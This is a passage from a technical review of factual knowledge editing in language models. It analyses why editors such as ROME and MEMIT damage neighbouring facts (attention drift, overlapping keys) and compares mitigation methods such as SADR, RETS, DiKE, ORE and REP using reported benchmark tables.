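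They also looked at the weight on the edited subject's last token alone, taking the largest change among the heads in each layer. This gave correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, compared with 0.49 and 0.42 for the weights on all other tokens. The difference is small, perhaps because the two measures overlap: a head's weights add up to 1, so any extra weight on the subject has to come from other tokens.

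The distance the edit moved the hidden state was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.31. This isn't strong evidence against the linear account, because the hidden state can move far in a direction that hardly affects the answer.

The correlations also can't show that drift causes the errors. A residual that strongly favours New York might both attract attention and make "New York" more likely in other ways.

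### Restoring the original attention weights

A stronger test changes the attention weights directly. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues replaced the edited model's attention weights with the original model's, in ten consecutive layers at a time. In the equation above, this removes the second term from those layers and leaves the first. In the middle and upper layers, it cut the probability of the inserted object by 54.0% on the distraction task and 89.6% on the relation task. Restoring only the attention weight from the last token to the subject's last token reduced the probability nearly as much.

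These are relative changes. The edited model gave the inserted object an average probability of 24.9% on the distraction task and 48.4% on the relation task, so cuts of this size would leave about 11% and 5%. The probability of the true answer rose by 28.6% on the distraction task and 739.2% on the relation task. A 739.2% rise from the relation task's average would put the true answer at about 28%, three times its probability in the unedited model. The patching experiment therefore probably used different prompts from those behind the averages, and the 89.6% cut on the relation task may not hold for the full dataset either.

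Even so, drift clearly causes a large part of the damage when the edited subject is in the prompt. It may supply less than 89.6% of the push towards the wrong answer, because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so removing part of the push can remove most of the wrong answer's probability. The key also matters, because the edit changed the hidden state at the subject's token when the key matched, and that change caused the heads to shift their attention weights.

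### A penalty on drift

Wang and colleagues then added a penalty to ROME's search for the new value, a method they call Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR). The penalty applies to any head that gives the subject's last token more weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit. It is the KL divergence between the head's old and new attention weights. Restricting only these heads worked better than restricting all heads.

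The table shows results for single ROME edits. In the second and third columns, the three scores are for the unedited model, ROME, and ROME with the penalty. Each score is the share of prompts on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. The last column gives the average probability of the inserted answer on reworded prompts, first without the penalty and then with it.

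| Model | Relation task | Distraction task | New object on reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 85.7%, 19.3%, 29.9% | 56.0%, 47.1%, 50.5% | 51.8% → 40.6% |
| GPT-J | 79.7%, 11.9%, 27.8% | 62.0%, 30.4%, 49.4% | 76.9% → 53.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.7%, 29.4%, 47.7% | 64.3%, 52.2%, 58.5% | 64.1% → 47.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 94.9%, 34.9%, 56.3% | 62.6%, 55.7%, 59.5% | 64.2% → 53.4% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 83.8%, 15.1%, 34.9% | 58.3%, 8.8%, 35.0% | 74.7% → 59.1% |

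The penalty makes the edits weaker. In GPT-J, the new object's probability on reworded prompts fell by almost a third. The usual score, the share of reworded prompts on which GPT-J preferred the new object, fell only from 99.6% to 96.4%, so it misses most of this weakening. But weaker edits don't fully explain the gains. Wang and colleagues also weakened ROME in other ways, by changing the number of search steps, the learning rate and the penalty on essence drift. SADR protected other facts better at the same edit strength.

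In every model, the penalty recovered a larger share of the loss on the distraction task (39% to 60%) than on the relation task (16% to 36%). The linear account may explain why. On the distraction task, the model's information about the Louvre is still intact, so it only has to stop attending to the Eiffel Tower. On the relation task, it has to get the tower's colour from the token whose value the edit replaced. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that edits may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject.

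But another possible reason is that the penalty restricts attention only on the prompt used for the edit, such as "Eiffel Tower is located in", so the heads could still drift on prompts about colour. Combining the penalty with the patching test would show how much drift remains on those prompts.

The problem also affects methods other than locate-then-edit. GPT-J did badly on the relation task after edits with MEND and with WISE, which stores edits in a side memory. Training these editors with a penalty on drift raised the score from 24.5% to 39.7% for MEND and from 25.2% to 36.4% for WISE.

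### Can an edit work without training attention?

ROME searches for a value that makes the new object likely, and a value can do this by making the subject's token attract more attention. To see how much ROME relies on this, Wang and colleagues made 100 edits to GPT-2 XL while blocking the gradients that pass through the attention weights. The search could still optimize the content that attention copied, but not how much attention the token attracted.

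With the modified search, about half of the edits still gave the new object a probability above 95%. For these facts, ordinary ROME had lowered the score on the distraction task from 56.0% to 16.0%, while the modified search lowered it only to 40.3%. For the other half, the score was 37.7% with the modified search and 9.0% with ordinary ROME, but the success rate of the edits fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. The facts that were hardest to edit with the modified search tended to be the ones for which ordinary ROME had caused the most drift (a correlation of 0.75).

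Many edits therefore don't need a search that exploits attention, but they still do some damage without it. The remaining damage could come from new content that the heads read at their old attention weights. It could also come from drift in those weights. Blocking the gradients doesn't hold the weights fixed, because any change to the subject's hidden state can alter the attention it receives.

### Is over-attention how all these edits work?

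*One Mask to Rule Them All* makes the stronger claim that ROME and MEMIT edits work through over-attention, and that they suppress old facts without overwriting them.

The main evidence comes from a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in the edited MLP matrix. Each zero in the mask sets the corresponding weight to zero. The researchers trained one mask for each model and editor. For ROME, they used 3,000 separate edits covering ten relations, and trained the mask to make the old answer more likely than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. They then tested it on 1,700 new edits. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once and trained a mask on the last edited layer.

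The table gives results for edits that the mask had not seen in training.

| Editor | Model | Weights removed | Old answer preferred to new | Original top answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
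| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

These rates are high. The 82% may be close to the most any reversal could achieve, since even unedited GPT-2 XL gives the false object a higher probability than the true one on about a fifth of CounterFact prompts. On ten relations not in the training data, the ROME masks made the old answer more probable than the new one again in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2-3B.

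The researchers measured how much each layer's output contributed to the new object's score. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the contribution of the edited MLP layer from 0.13 to 4.55, and the attention layers above it also contributed much more. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increase in the attention layers' contribution came later, in layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removed most of the increase in both models. When the researchers kept the mask on during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%.

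This evidence does not establish that over-attention is the mechanism. The study defines over-attention by how much attention contributes to the answer's score, and does not measure the attention weights. That contribution includes both terms of the equation above. If the edit writes "Rome" into the Eiffel Tower's hidden state, attention will contribute more to "Rome" even if every head keeps the same attention weights.

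The mask also acts before attention does. It changes the edited MLP matrix, so it can stop the new information from entering the model. The attention layers above would then have nothing new to copy, whether the edit had worked through drift or through its content. To isolate the effect of drift, the researchers would have to leave the edited matrix as it is and restore the attention weights, as Wang and colleagues did.

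*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It measured similar contributions in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B after ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt and changes no weights. With all four methods, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most of the increase in the new answer. These models seem to normally use this attention to move a fact to the end of a prompt, however they got the fact.

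Attention to the edited subject doesn't have to cause damage. In Llama-2 7B, Cao and colleagues found that in-context editing scored 86% on unrelated facts about the edited subject, while ROME scored 53%. The gap was smaller in GPT-2 XL, where in-context editing scored 39% and ROME scored 27%.

The blocking test has similar limits. More than a third of the edits still succeeded with the mask on, so the masked weights aren't strictly necessary. If the mask was still active when the researchers tested the new facts, it would also have cancelled part of each edit, much as it did in the reversal test. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop in success comes from damaging the layer in general.

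### Why can one mask reverse many edits?

In the study's analysis of GPT-2 XL, the average size of the edit's change at the masked positions was only about a tenth of the average across all positions. The mask therefore probably removes more of the layer's original weights than of the edit itself. If so, one mask works on many facts because it alters the layer in a fixed way that happens to counteract most edits, rather than because all edits change the same few weights.

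This could happen if the residuals of different edits share a component. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found signs of such a component in Gemma-2-2B after MEMIT edits. They broke the model's activity down into features (patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept) and compared them before and after each edit. One new feature with no clear meaning appeared at the subject's token in 12 of 25 edits to mostly unrelated facts. They suggest that it marks the editing itself rather than any particular fact. Their tool was built for the unedited model and fits the edited one less well, so some of the new features may be artefacts.

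A shared component might draw the model's attention to edited subjects. That would support a weaker version of the mask study's claim. Researchers could test for this effect by removing the component and measuring the attention weights.

A simpler way to undo an edit is to set the weights it changed most to zero. In the mask study, doing this to the 30% of weights that had changed most reversed over 90% of edits. This is less surprising given that a rank-one matrix tends to have most of its size in relatively few entries. If the entries of its two vectors were normally distributed, the largest 30% of the matrix's entries by magnitude would hold more than 90% of its total squared size.

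In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed edits without needing to know which weights had changed. They split the edited matrix into rank-one parts and removed the largest. This restored the original next token for 87% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, but only 32% in GPT-J and 5% in Llama-3-8B. Removing up to 15 parts raised the figure to 80% in both GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2 XL, the largest part had almost the same direction as the edit, so the method worked because the edit stood out from the rest of the matrix.

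All three methods bring back many old answers. We should expect this of any edit that only adds a rank-one matrix to one layer, so we can't infer from this result how the edit suppressed those answers.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that attention can also bring an old answer back. When they put text about the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", before the prompt, edited models often reverted to that answer. Certain attention heads in later layers were partly responsible, though they may have just copied the name from the added text. Either way, attention in these layers can favour the old answer as well as the new one, depending on what else is in the prompt.

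### Comparing the two accounts

The clearest evidence comes from asking the same kind of question about a different subject, with and without the edited subject in the prompt. In GPT-J, a ROME edit lowers the score on these questions by about 2 points when the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject, and by about 32 points when the edited statement precedes the question.

In the distraction task, the edited subject's own key retrieves the new value, so a low score is no evidence that different subjects have overlapping keys. The subject's key probably matches the key used for the edit less closely when the edit is to a deeper layer, since *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that one subject's keys in differently worded prompts become less similar in deeper layers.

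When the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject, no attention head can attend to it, so the damage has to start at another token whose key overlaps with the edited one. This is usually the last token of the subject in the prompt, though it could also be a word elsewhere in the prompt. The edit disturbs some of these other subjects more than others. The similarity between their representations and the edited subject's predicts these differences well, but attention to the edited subject can't explain them.

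Attention still matters in these cases because it must carry the leaked share to the end of the prompt. If that share also made the other subject's token attract more attention, a penalty on drift should help here too. With ROME, the penalty raised the ordinary neighbourhood score by at most 1.3 points in any of the five models and slightly lowered it in one. The margin of error was about 1 point, so any effect is small.

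Both steps matter for unrelated facts about the edited subject. The shared key supplies the new value, and attention reads it out even when the question is about something else, such as colour. Friedman and Song's features illustrate this. After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location in the model to Rome, a feature that promotes the word "Italy" appeared at the tower's last token, and features connected with Rome appeared at the end of the prompt.

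Attention drift explains why the model gives the new object as an answer to the wrong question, which the formula for p can't explain by itself. But it doesn't easily explain why Takahashi and colleagues' edits often led to some third answer, which suggests that the edits also destroyed information. It also doesn't explain why MEMIT's batches of edits about John Smith fail, whereas writing several values to one key explains this directly.

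*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* offers a third explanation, "editing overfit". It argues that editing methods put too much weight on linking the edit prompt to the new object, so the edited model gives that object too high a probability elsewhere. This is compatible with both accounts. In the linear account, overfitting means that the residual pushes towards the new object more than necessary. In the attention account, drift is one way the search produces such a large push.

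Researchers could separate the effect of attention drift from that of the edited hidden state by copying only the edited model's attention weights into the original model. The heads would give the Eiffel Tower too much weight, but its hidden state would still encode Paris. If drift does harm mainly by spreading the new value, "New York" should hardly become more likely. If drift also does harm by drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt, the model should make mistakes about the Louvre's location or the tower's colour, even though it never received the new fact.

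## Can an edit be confined, and what do the attempts show about the cause?

No editing method has yet confined an edit to a single fact, but several reduce its spread either to similar subjects or to other facts about the same subject. Comparing them also tests the linear account, because some change the key and others change only the value. Reading the key from a different token moves most of the damage from the edited subject's other facts to other subjects, as the account predicts. A better value protects some facts that share the edited key, so a fact that shares the key can be damaged but isn't always.

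### Reading the key from the relation

ROME reads its key at the last token of the subject's name. *Relation Also Knows* proposes an editor called RETS, which instead reads the key at the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of". RETS also edits a later layer (36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, 18 of 28 in GPT-J and 23 of 32 in Llama-2 7B). Attention in the preceding layers can bring information about the name to the relation's last token, so the key can reflect both the subject and the relation.

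Liu, Liu and colleagues chose this position using a version of causal tracing that adds noise to the relation's tokens rather than the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an MLP output at the last relation token raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.23 percentage points, averaged over layers. No other position gave more than 0.06. But in these prompts the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the answer. Restoring its state would therefore help almost regardless of where the model stores the fact, so the tracing result is weaker evidence than the editing results.

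The table shows results for RETS with and without its constraint that protects other subjects. "Other subjects" is the neighbourhood score and "Same subject" is R-Specificity. Fluency measures how varied the generated text is, and a low score means it is repetitive.

| Model | Editor | Reworded | Other subjects | Same subject | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% | 622.6 |
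| GPT-2 XL | RETS, no constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% | 626.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% | 577.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% | 620.5 |
| GPT-J | RETS, no constraint | 82.0% | 23.7% | 90.7% | 618.1 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% | 542.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% | not given |
| Llama-2 7B | RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% | not given |

Without the constraint, RETS reverses ROME's pattern. In GPT-2 XL, the same-subject score rises from 41.1% to 86.9%, while the score for other subjects falls from 76.0% to 35.1%. The linear account predicts this reversal. Prompts about different people's citizenship end in the same words and take the same kind of answer, so their keys at the last token should overlap strongly. A prompt about Reus's club ends differently, so its key should overlap less with theirs.

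Liu, Liu and colleagues did not measure these overlaps, and RETS and ROME edit at different layers as well as different tokens. But they ran both editors at a range of layers on 50 prompts, and no layer gave ROME scores as balanced as those of RETS in the middle and later layers. The choice of layer alone therefore probably does not explain the difference.

The choice of token also explains why RETS edits carry over to fewer reworded prompts. A reworded prompt usually keeps the subject's name but rewords the relation, so ROME's key stays much the same while RETS's key changes. In GPT-2 XL, the score for reworded prompts is only 67.2% even without the constraint, so the constraint did not cause the loss there. In GPT-J, the constraint lowered the score further, from 82.0% to 74.2%.

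### What does it cost to protect other subjects?

RETS's constraint collects keys from prompts about several other subjects, also at the last relation token, and adds them to the memories that the formula is meant to preserve. If these keys are the columns of Kᵣ, the formula uses C + KᵣKᵣᵀ in place of C. Directions that the protected keys share then count as common directions, so the edit has to rely on what distinguishes the edited subject from the others. The constraint recovered most of the loss on other subjects but reduced the gain on the same subject by about 8 points.

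It also lowered fluency, from 626.1 to 577.4 in GPT-2 XL and from 618.1 to 542.4 in GPT-J. The linear account suggests a reason. Using C alone already keeps the mean squared effect on ordinary text as small as possible, so any extra constraint must increase it. The increase depends on how similar the protected keys are to the edited one. Suppose that an edit must give no share at all to one other key of the same length after whitening. If the cosine between the two whitened keys is c, the typical share that ordinary keys receive grows by a factor of

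1/√(1 − c²)

At c = 0.35 the factor is only 1.07, but it is 2.3 at c = 0.9 and 7.1 at c = 0.99. It is therefore much larger for separating two nearly identical keys than for protecting a moderately similar one. If the keys at the end of "is a citizen of" are very similar for different people, the constraint would disturb a lot of other text, which could make the model's writing more repetitive. Measuring the cosines would show whether they are high enough to explain the drop.

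ROME can't use a similar constraint to protect the subject's other facts, because they share the edited key.

### A value that spares the neighbours

Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, kept the key and changed the search for the value. One of their edits makes Honda the producer of the iPad. The ordinary search looks for a change δ to the hidden state at "iPad" that makes "Honda" likely. Their version adds a term for one neighbour, here the iPhone 11:

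−log P[Apple | iPhone 11 is produced by, h + δ]

The term applies the same δ to the neighbour's hidden state and penalises δ if "Apple" becomes less likely. In the linear account, this tests the worst case, in which the neighbour's key receives the whole residual. The method searches for a residual that pushes the iPad towards Honda without also pushing the iPhone, but it does not reduce the overlap p.

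The table compares ordinary edits with neighbour-assisted ones on 739 to 1,340 CounterFact records, depending on the model. The researchers repeated each batch of edits until the new answer's probability nearly reached the search's target. "Old answer preferred" is the usual two-answer comparison for neighbours, and "Old answer first" requires the old answer to remain the model's most likely answer.

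| Model | Editor | Reworded | Old answer preferred | Old answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 74% → 70% | 77% → 95% | 52% → 86% |
| GPT-2 XL | PMET | 68% → 64% | 86% → 97% | 67% → 85% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97% → 92% | 83% → 95% | 63% → 81% |
| GPT-J | PMET | 93% → 89% | 84% → 94% | 65% → 80% |
| Llama-2 7B | PMET | 89% → 75% | 92% → 76% | 70% → 26% |

On the two GPT models, including one neighbour per edit in the search was enough to protect many others left out of it, though scores on reworded prompts fell by 4 or 5 points. This supports the idea that the same vector can affect different subjects differently, which Takahashi and colleagues' results on small models also suggested. The damage therefore depends only partly on the size of the leak.

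The method failed in Llama-2 7B. The ordinary edits met the stopping rule after three rounds, but the neighbour-assisted edits still had not met it after ten. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how poorly it predicts the next word, rose from 31 to 1,414, so the low scores in that row probably reflect a general breakdown of the model.

The test also gives little evidence about neighbours that don't share the old answer, because all of a record's neighbours in CounterFact do. A residual that keeps "Apple" likely for the iPhone 11 should also help the other Apple products in the test, but it may not protect a Samsung phone, whose key could overlap just as much with the iPad's. An editor could add more neighbours to the search, but would have to know which ones are at risk. Baghel and colleagues call finding all the possible neighbours of a fact a highly challenging problem.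 They could not use zsRE because it has only one neighbour per record, and they needed one for the search and at least one more for the test.

### Separating one fact from a subject's other facts

A similar approach can protect other facts about the edited subject. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built an editor called DiKE that first splits the subject's hidden state into a part related to the edited fact and a part that is not. If hₛ is the hidden state at the end of the subject's name and hᵣ is the one at the end of the prompt, the two parts are

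zᵣ = f(W₁hₛ + W₂hᵣ) and zᵤ = f(W₃hₛ + W₄hᵣ)

where f is a nonlinear function. Training teaches these matrices to separate the information. When zᵣ replaces the subject's hidden state, the model should still answer the question about the edited relation. When zᵤ replaces it, the model should still answer questions about the subject's other relations. Another pair of matrices learns to rebuild the original hidden state from the two parts. The researchers train this module once and then use it for every edit. Only 1.39% of the subjects in the FINE-KED test also appeared in its training data.

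DiKE searches for the new answer by changing zᵣ alone, and then filters the weight change:

Ŵ = W + (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the change from MEMIT's formula and I is the identity matrix. The filter acts on the output side of the matrix, so every key receives the same share as under MEMIT, but of a different vector. If W₃ stretches a direction by a factor of 3, the filter cuts the residual along that direction to a tenth. The filter therefore removes most of the changes that would affect zᵤ, the part that holds the subject's other facts.

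The table gives the share of other facts about the edited subject that models answered correctly on FINE-KED. Zhang and colleagues made MEMIT-C by adding some of the subject's other facts to MEMIT as constraints on each edit.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | MEMIT-C | DiKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 65.8% | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-J | 87.6% | 50.3% | 59.7% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
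| Llama-3-8B | 80.9% | 53.0% | 61.5% | 66.3% | 70.6% |

DiKE avoided between a third and almost half of MEMIT's losses, and at least 97% of its edits succeeded. On CounterFact, its edits to Llama-3-8B also generalised slightly better than MEMIT's, carrying over to 96.6% of reworded prompts against 94.6%, and its neighbourhood score was slightly higher (82.8% against 80.9%).

These results suggest that much of the damage to a subject's other facts comes from how editing methods choose the value, because DiKE reads its key from the same place as MEMIT. The attention-drift penalty, which also leaves the key unchanged, supports this. In an ablation on Llama-3-8B, scores dropped substantially when the search changed the whole hidden state instead of zᵣ, and less when the filter was removed. Choosing a more specific value therefore seems to matter more than filtering it afterwards.

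More than half of the damage remained, though. The module may separate the facts imperfectly, or later layers may use some of the same directions for several relations. FINE-KED may also be an easier test than one in which the name comes first. Its prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The name of the father of Mitch McConnell is", so the keys for two facts about McConnell can differ slightly. That would help to explain why DiKE's success rate stayed close to 100% in most tests with up to eight edits about one subject. Such a rate should be very hard to reach if an editor has to write all the edits to exactly the same key.

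### Removing directions that many edits share

*Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) is based on the idea that edits interfere because they share general meaning or sentence structure. To test this, Yu and colleagues used MEMIT to insert new capitals for many countries in Llama-3-8B. In French, 71% of the edits succeeded, as did 64% in Chinese and 56% when half were in each language, compared with 86% for a mixed set of unrelated facts.

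Similar keys could explain part of this drop, because MEMIT mixes the residuals of edits whose keys overlap. If the words for "the capital of" come before each country's name, they could add a common component to the keys. But the mixed-language batch did worst. If similar keys were the cause, it should have done better than the others, since keys from different languages are presumably less alike. The study did not measure the keys, and conflicts elsewhere in the model could also be responsible.

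Yu and colleagues' editor, ORE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trained networks that adjust hidden states at four layers. To find the adjustment for a fact, it takes the hidden state at the end of a sentence with the new answer and subtracts the one for the same sentence with the model's current answer. It then removes the part of this difference that lies along four "general" directions, which come from a principal component analysis (PCA) of 2,000 similarly built sentences about other facts:

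Δ_orth = Δ − UUᵀΔ

The columns of U are the four directions. In the test with capitals, ORE succeeded on 92% of the edits, and the cosine similarity between its changes and those directions was about a sixth of MEMIT's.

This doesn't show that shared directions caused MEMIT's failures. ORE is trained to reduce the similarity, so we would expect a low value whatever the cause. The four directions also may not capture what the sentences have in common. PCA normally subtracts the average first, so its components describe the main ways the sentences differ. Anything the two versions of a sentence share should also largely cancel when ORE subtracts one from the other.

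The ablation, which removed the orthogonality term, is more informative. With 1,000 zsRE edits, it lowered edit success from 95.5% to 93.3% and success on reworded questions from 92.2% to 88.8%. Specificity hardly changed (29.0% with the term and 29.2% without), although zsRE is a poor test of specificity. The term seems to help edits work, but there is no evidence that it protects other facts.

ORE did well overall on Llama-3-8B. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, it succeeded on 92.2% of reworded prompts, compared with 69.6% for MEMIT, though its neighbourhood score was lower (83.1% against 88.3%). Its gate, a small network that controls whether ORE intervenes at each token, may explain much of this result. The gate is trained to open at the edited subjects and stay closed on unrelated text. Removing it lowered success on reworded zsRE questions by more than 6 points. Because the gate is a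 nonlinear detector, it can separate hidden states that a rank-one edit would treat as similar.

### Giving a subject's different names the same key

An edit can also reach too little, because the subject's other names may have very different keys. Yan and colleagues address this with the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), a small adapter in front of the edited matrix:

k̂ = k + g(k) · f(k)

The function f moves a key, and the gate g controls whether the move is applied at each token. For each edit, training increases the whitened overlap between the edited key k* and the keys of the subject's other names, while a second loss term keeps k* in place. Yan and colleagues call this contrastive learning, which usually means pulling some examples together and pushing others apart. Their loss has no term that pushes other subjects away, so the method relies on the gate staying closed for those subjects.

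The table shows results on CounterFact before and after adding REP, for names that the adapter did not see in training. Locality is the share of related facts that the edit left intact. EMMET edits facts in batches, like MEMIT, and fits the new facts exactly, like ROME.

| Model | Editor | Success with unseen names | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 62.6% → 75.5% | 96.1% → 94.6% |
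| Llama-2-7B | EMMET | 60.9% → 82.9% | 93.8% → 92.2% |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 71.8% → 84.8% | 94.1% → 92.8% |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 82.4% → 89.2% | 89.2% → 85.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 62.7% → 75.6% | 95.6% → 91.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 74.8% → 89.7% | 90.3% → 81.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | EMMET | 70.5% → 89.2% | 92.5% → 76.4% |

This is good evidence for the linear account, because the experiment changes the keys directly. After the adapter moved a name's key closer to k*, the edit worked on that name more often. With ROME on Llama-2-7B, the gain was 13 points for unseen names and 27 points for names in the training set, whose keys the adapter was trained to move.

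The harm to other subjects varied widely between models. With EMMET, REP lowered locality by less than 2 points in Llama-2-7B but by 16 in Qwen2-7B, for a similar gain. The paper's introduction reports a drop of less than 1.6 points, which roughly fits Llama-2 but not the other two models. A likely cause is that the gate sometimes opens for the wrong subject. The adapter then moves that subject's key towards k*, and the subject receives much more of the edit than it would without REP. Raising the gate's threshold improved locality, but past some point the edit reached fewer of the edited subject's other names.

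Some of the added reach may be undesirable. REP also trains on names with their tokens in scrambled order, and success on scrambles from the training set rose from 13.0% to 59.9% with ROME on Llama-2-7B. But different people can have the same names in a different order, so an edit that ignores order could affect the wrong person. REP also does not protect the subject's other facts. Because it makes more names match the edited key, the edit could damage those facts under more names, which Yan and colleagues did not test.

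### Does an edit that generalises have to spread?

An edit should change the answer for every wording of its fact and for no other fact. Under the margin condition, the leak p·b must exceed the old answer's lead m for each rewording or alias and stay below it for everything else. Yan and colleagues derive a similar pair of bounds: a minimum overlap for keys that should respond to the edit, and a maximum for keys that should not, above which damage is possible but not certain. Both bounds are inversely proportional to the length of the new value vector, so a stronger edit reaches more aliases but also puts more subjects at risk.

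For example, suppose that the edited key has an overlap of 0.4 with an alias of Michael Jordan and 0.35 with Kobe Bryant. If the old answer leads by 3 in both cases and the edit applies the same push to both, scaled by overlap, the alias's answer changes once the push exceeds 7.5, and Bryant's changes at about 8.6. Only a push between these values changes the alias's answer without changing Bryant's. If the alias had an overlap of 0.3, any push strong enough to change its answer would also change Bryant's.

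Baghel and colleagues found the same trade-off when they repeated batches of 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B to strengthen them. After three rounds of MEMIT, the share of reworded prompts on which the new answer ranked first rose from 52.7% to 68.7%, while the share of neighbours whose old answer stayed first fell from 81.0% to 74.7%. AlphaEdit produced a similar trade-off.

The trade-off is milder when other subjects' keys are far away. Liu, Si and colleagues tested an editor called RoSE on several facts per subject. RoSE replaces C with the identity matrix and searches for values that work across statements, questions and instructions. Compared with MEMIT-Merge, which also finds one value for all of a subject's edits, RoSE raised success in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 75.5% to 86.7% on instruction-style questions and from 52.8% to 63.8% on reworded ones. Locality fell only from 63.8% to 63.3%.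 Removing either change made the edits less successful, so part of the gain came from replacing C.

Liu, Si and colleagues conclude that C is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are almost at right angles. That is true of most pairs, but an average locality score can hide damage to the closest ones. Without C, a key of the same length as the edited key receives a share of the edit roughly equal to the raw cosine between the two. The iPhone 11 would therefore receive about half of an edit to the iPhone 16.

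An editor can also cover several of a subject's names by writing the same residual to each name's key separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* proves that if an edit uses a single key for a family of questions, the average of the questions' keys gives it the greatest average reach. But if two names have unrelated keys, their average matches neither of them well. By the same algebra as before, writing to n unrelated keys of equal length raises the typical share that ordinary text receives by a factor of only √n. With the earlier estimate of 1/80 for one key, ten names would bring it to about 4%. Bryant's share would hardly change unless his key was also close to one of the added keys.

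This works only for names that someone has listed, so an edit must still apply broadly enough to cover wordings nobody anticipated. Null-space projection does not remove that need because it still uses the subject's key. External memories have their own lookup keys, which can fail to match a reworded prompt. In *EngramEdit* (2026), fewer than 2% of reworded prompts activated none of the entries for their fact, but these prompts accounted for half of the failures.

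Better keys therefore help most when the keys of two subjects overlap only partly, as Jordan's and Bryant's seem to. A linear edit can then tell the subjects apart with little disruption, if the editor knows which subject to protect. Separating keys that nearly coincide is much harder because it disturbs ordinary text. Separating them is impossible when they are identical, as they are for all of Marco Reus's facts when the prompts begin with his name. The editor then has to act at a later token, as RETS does, or find a value that changes one fact and preserves the other, as DiKE partly does.
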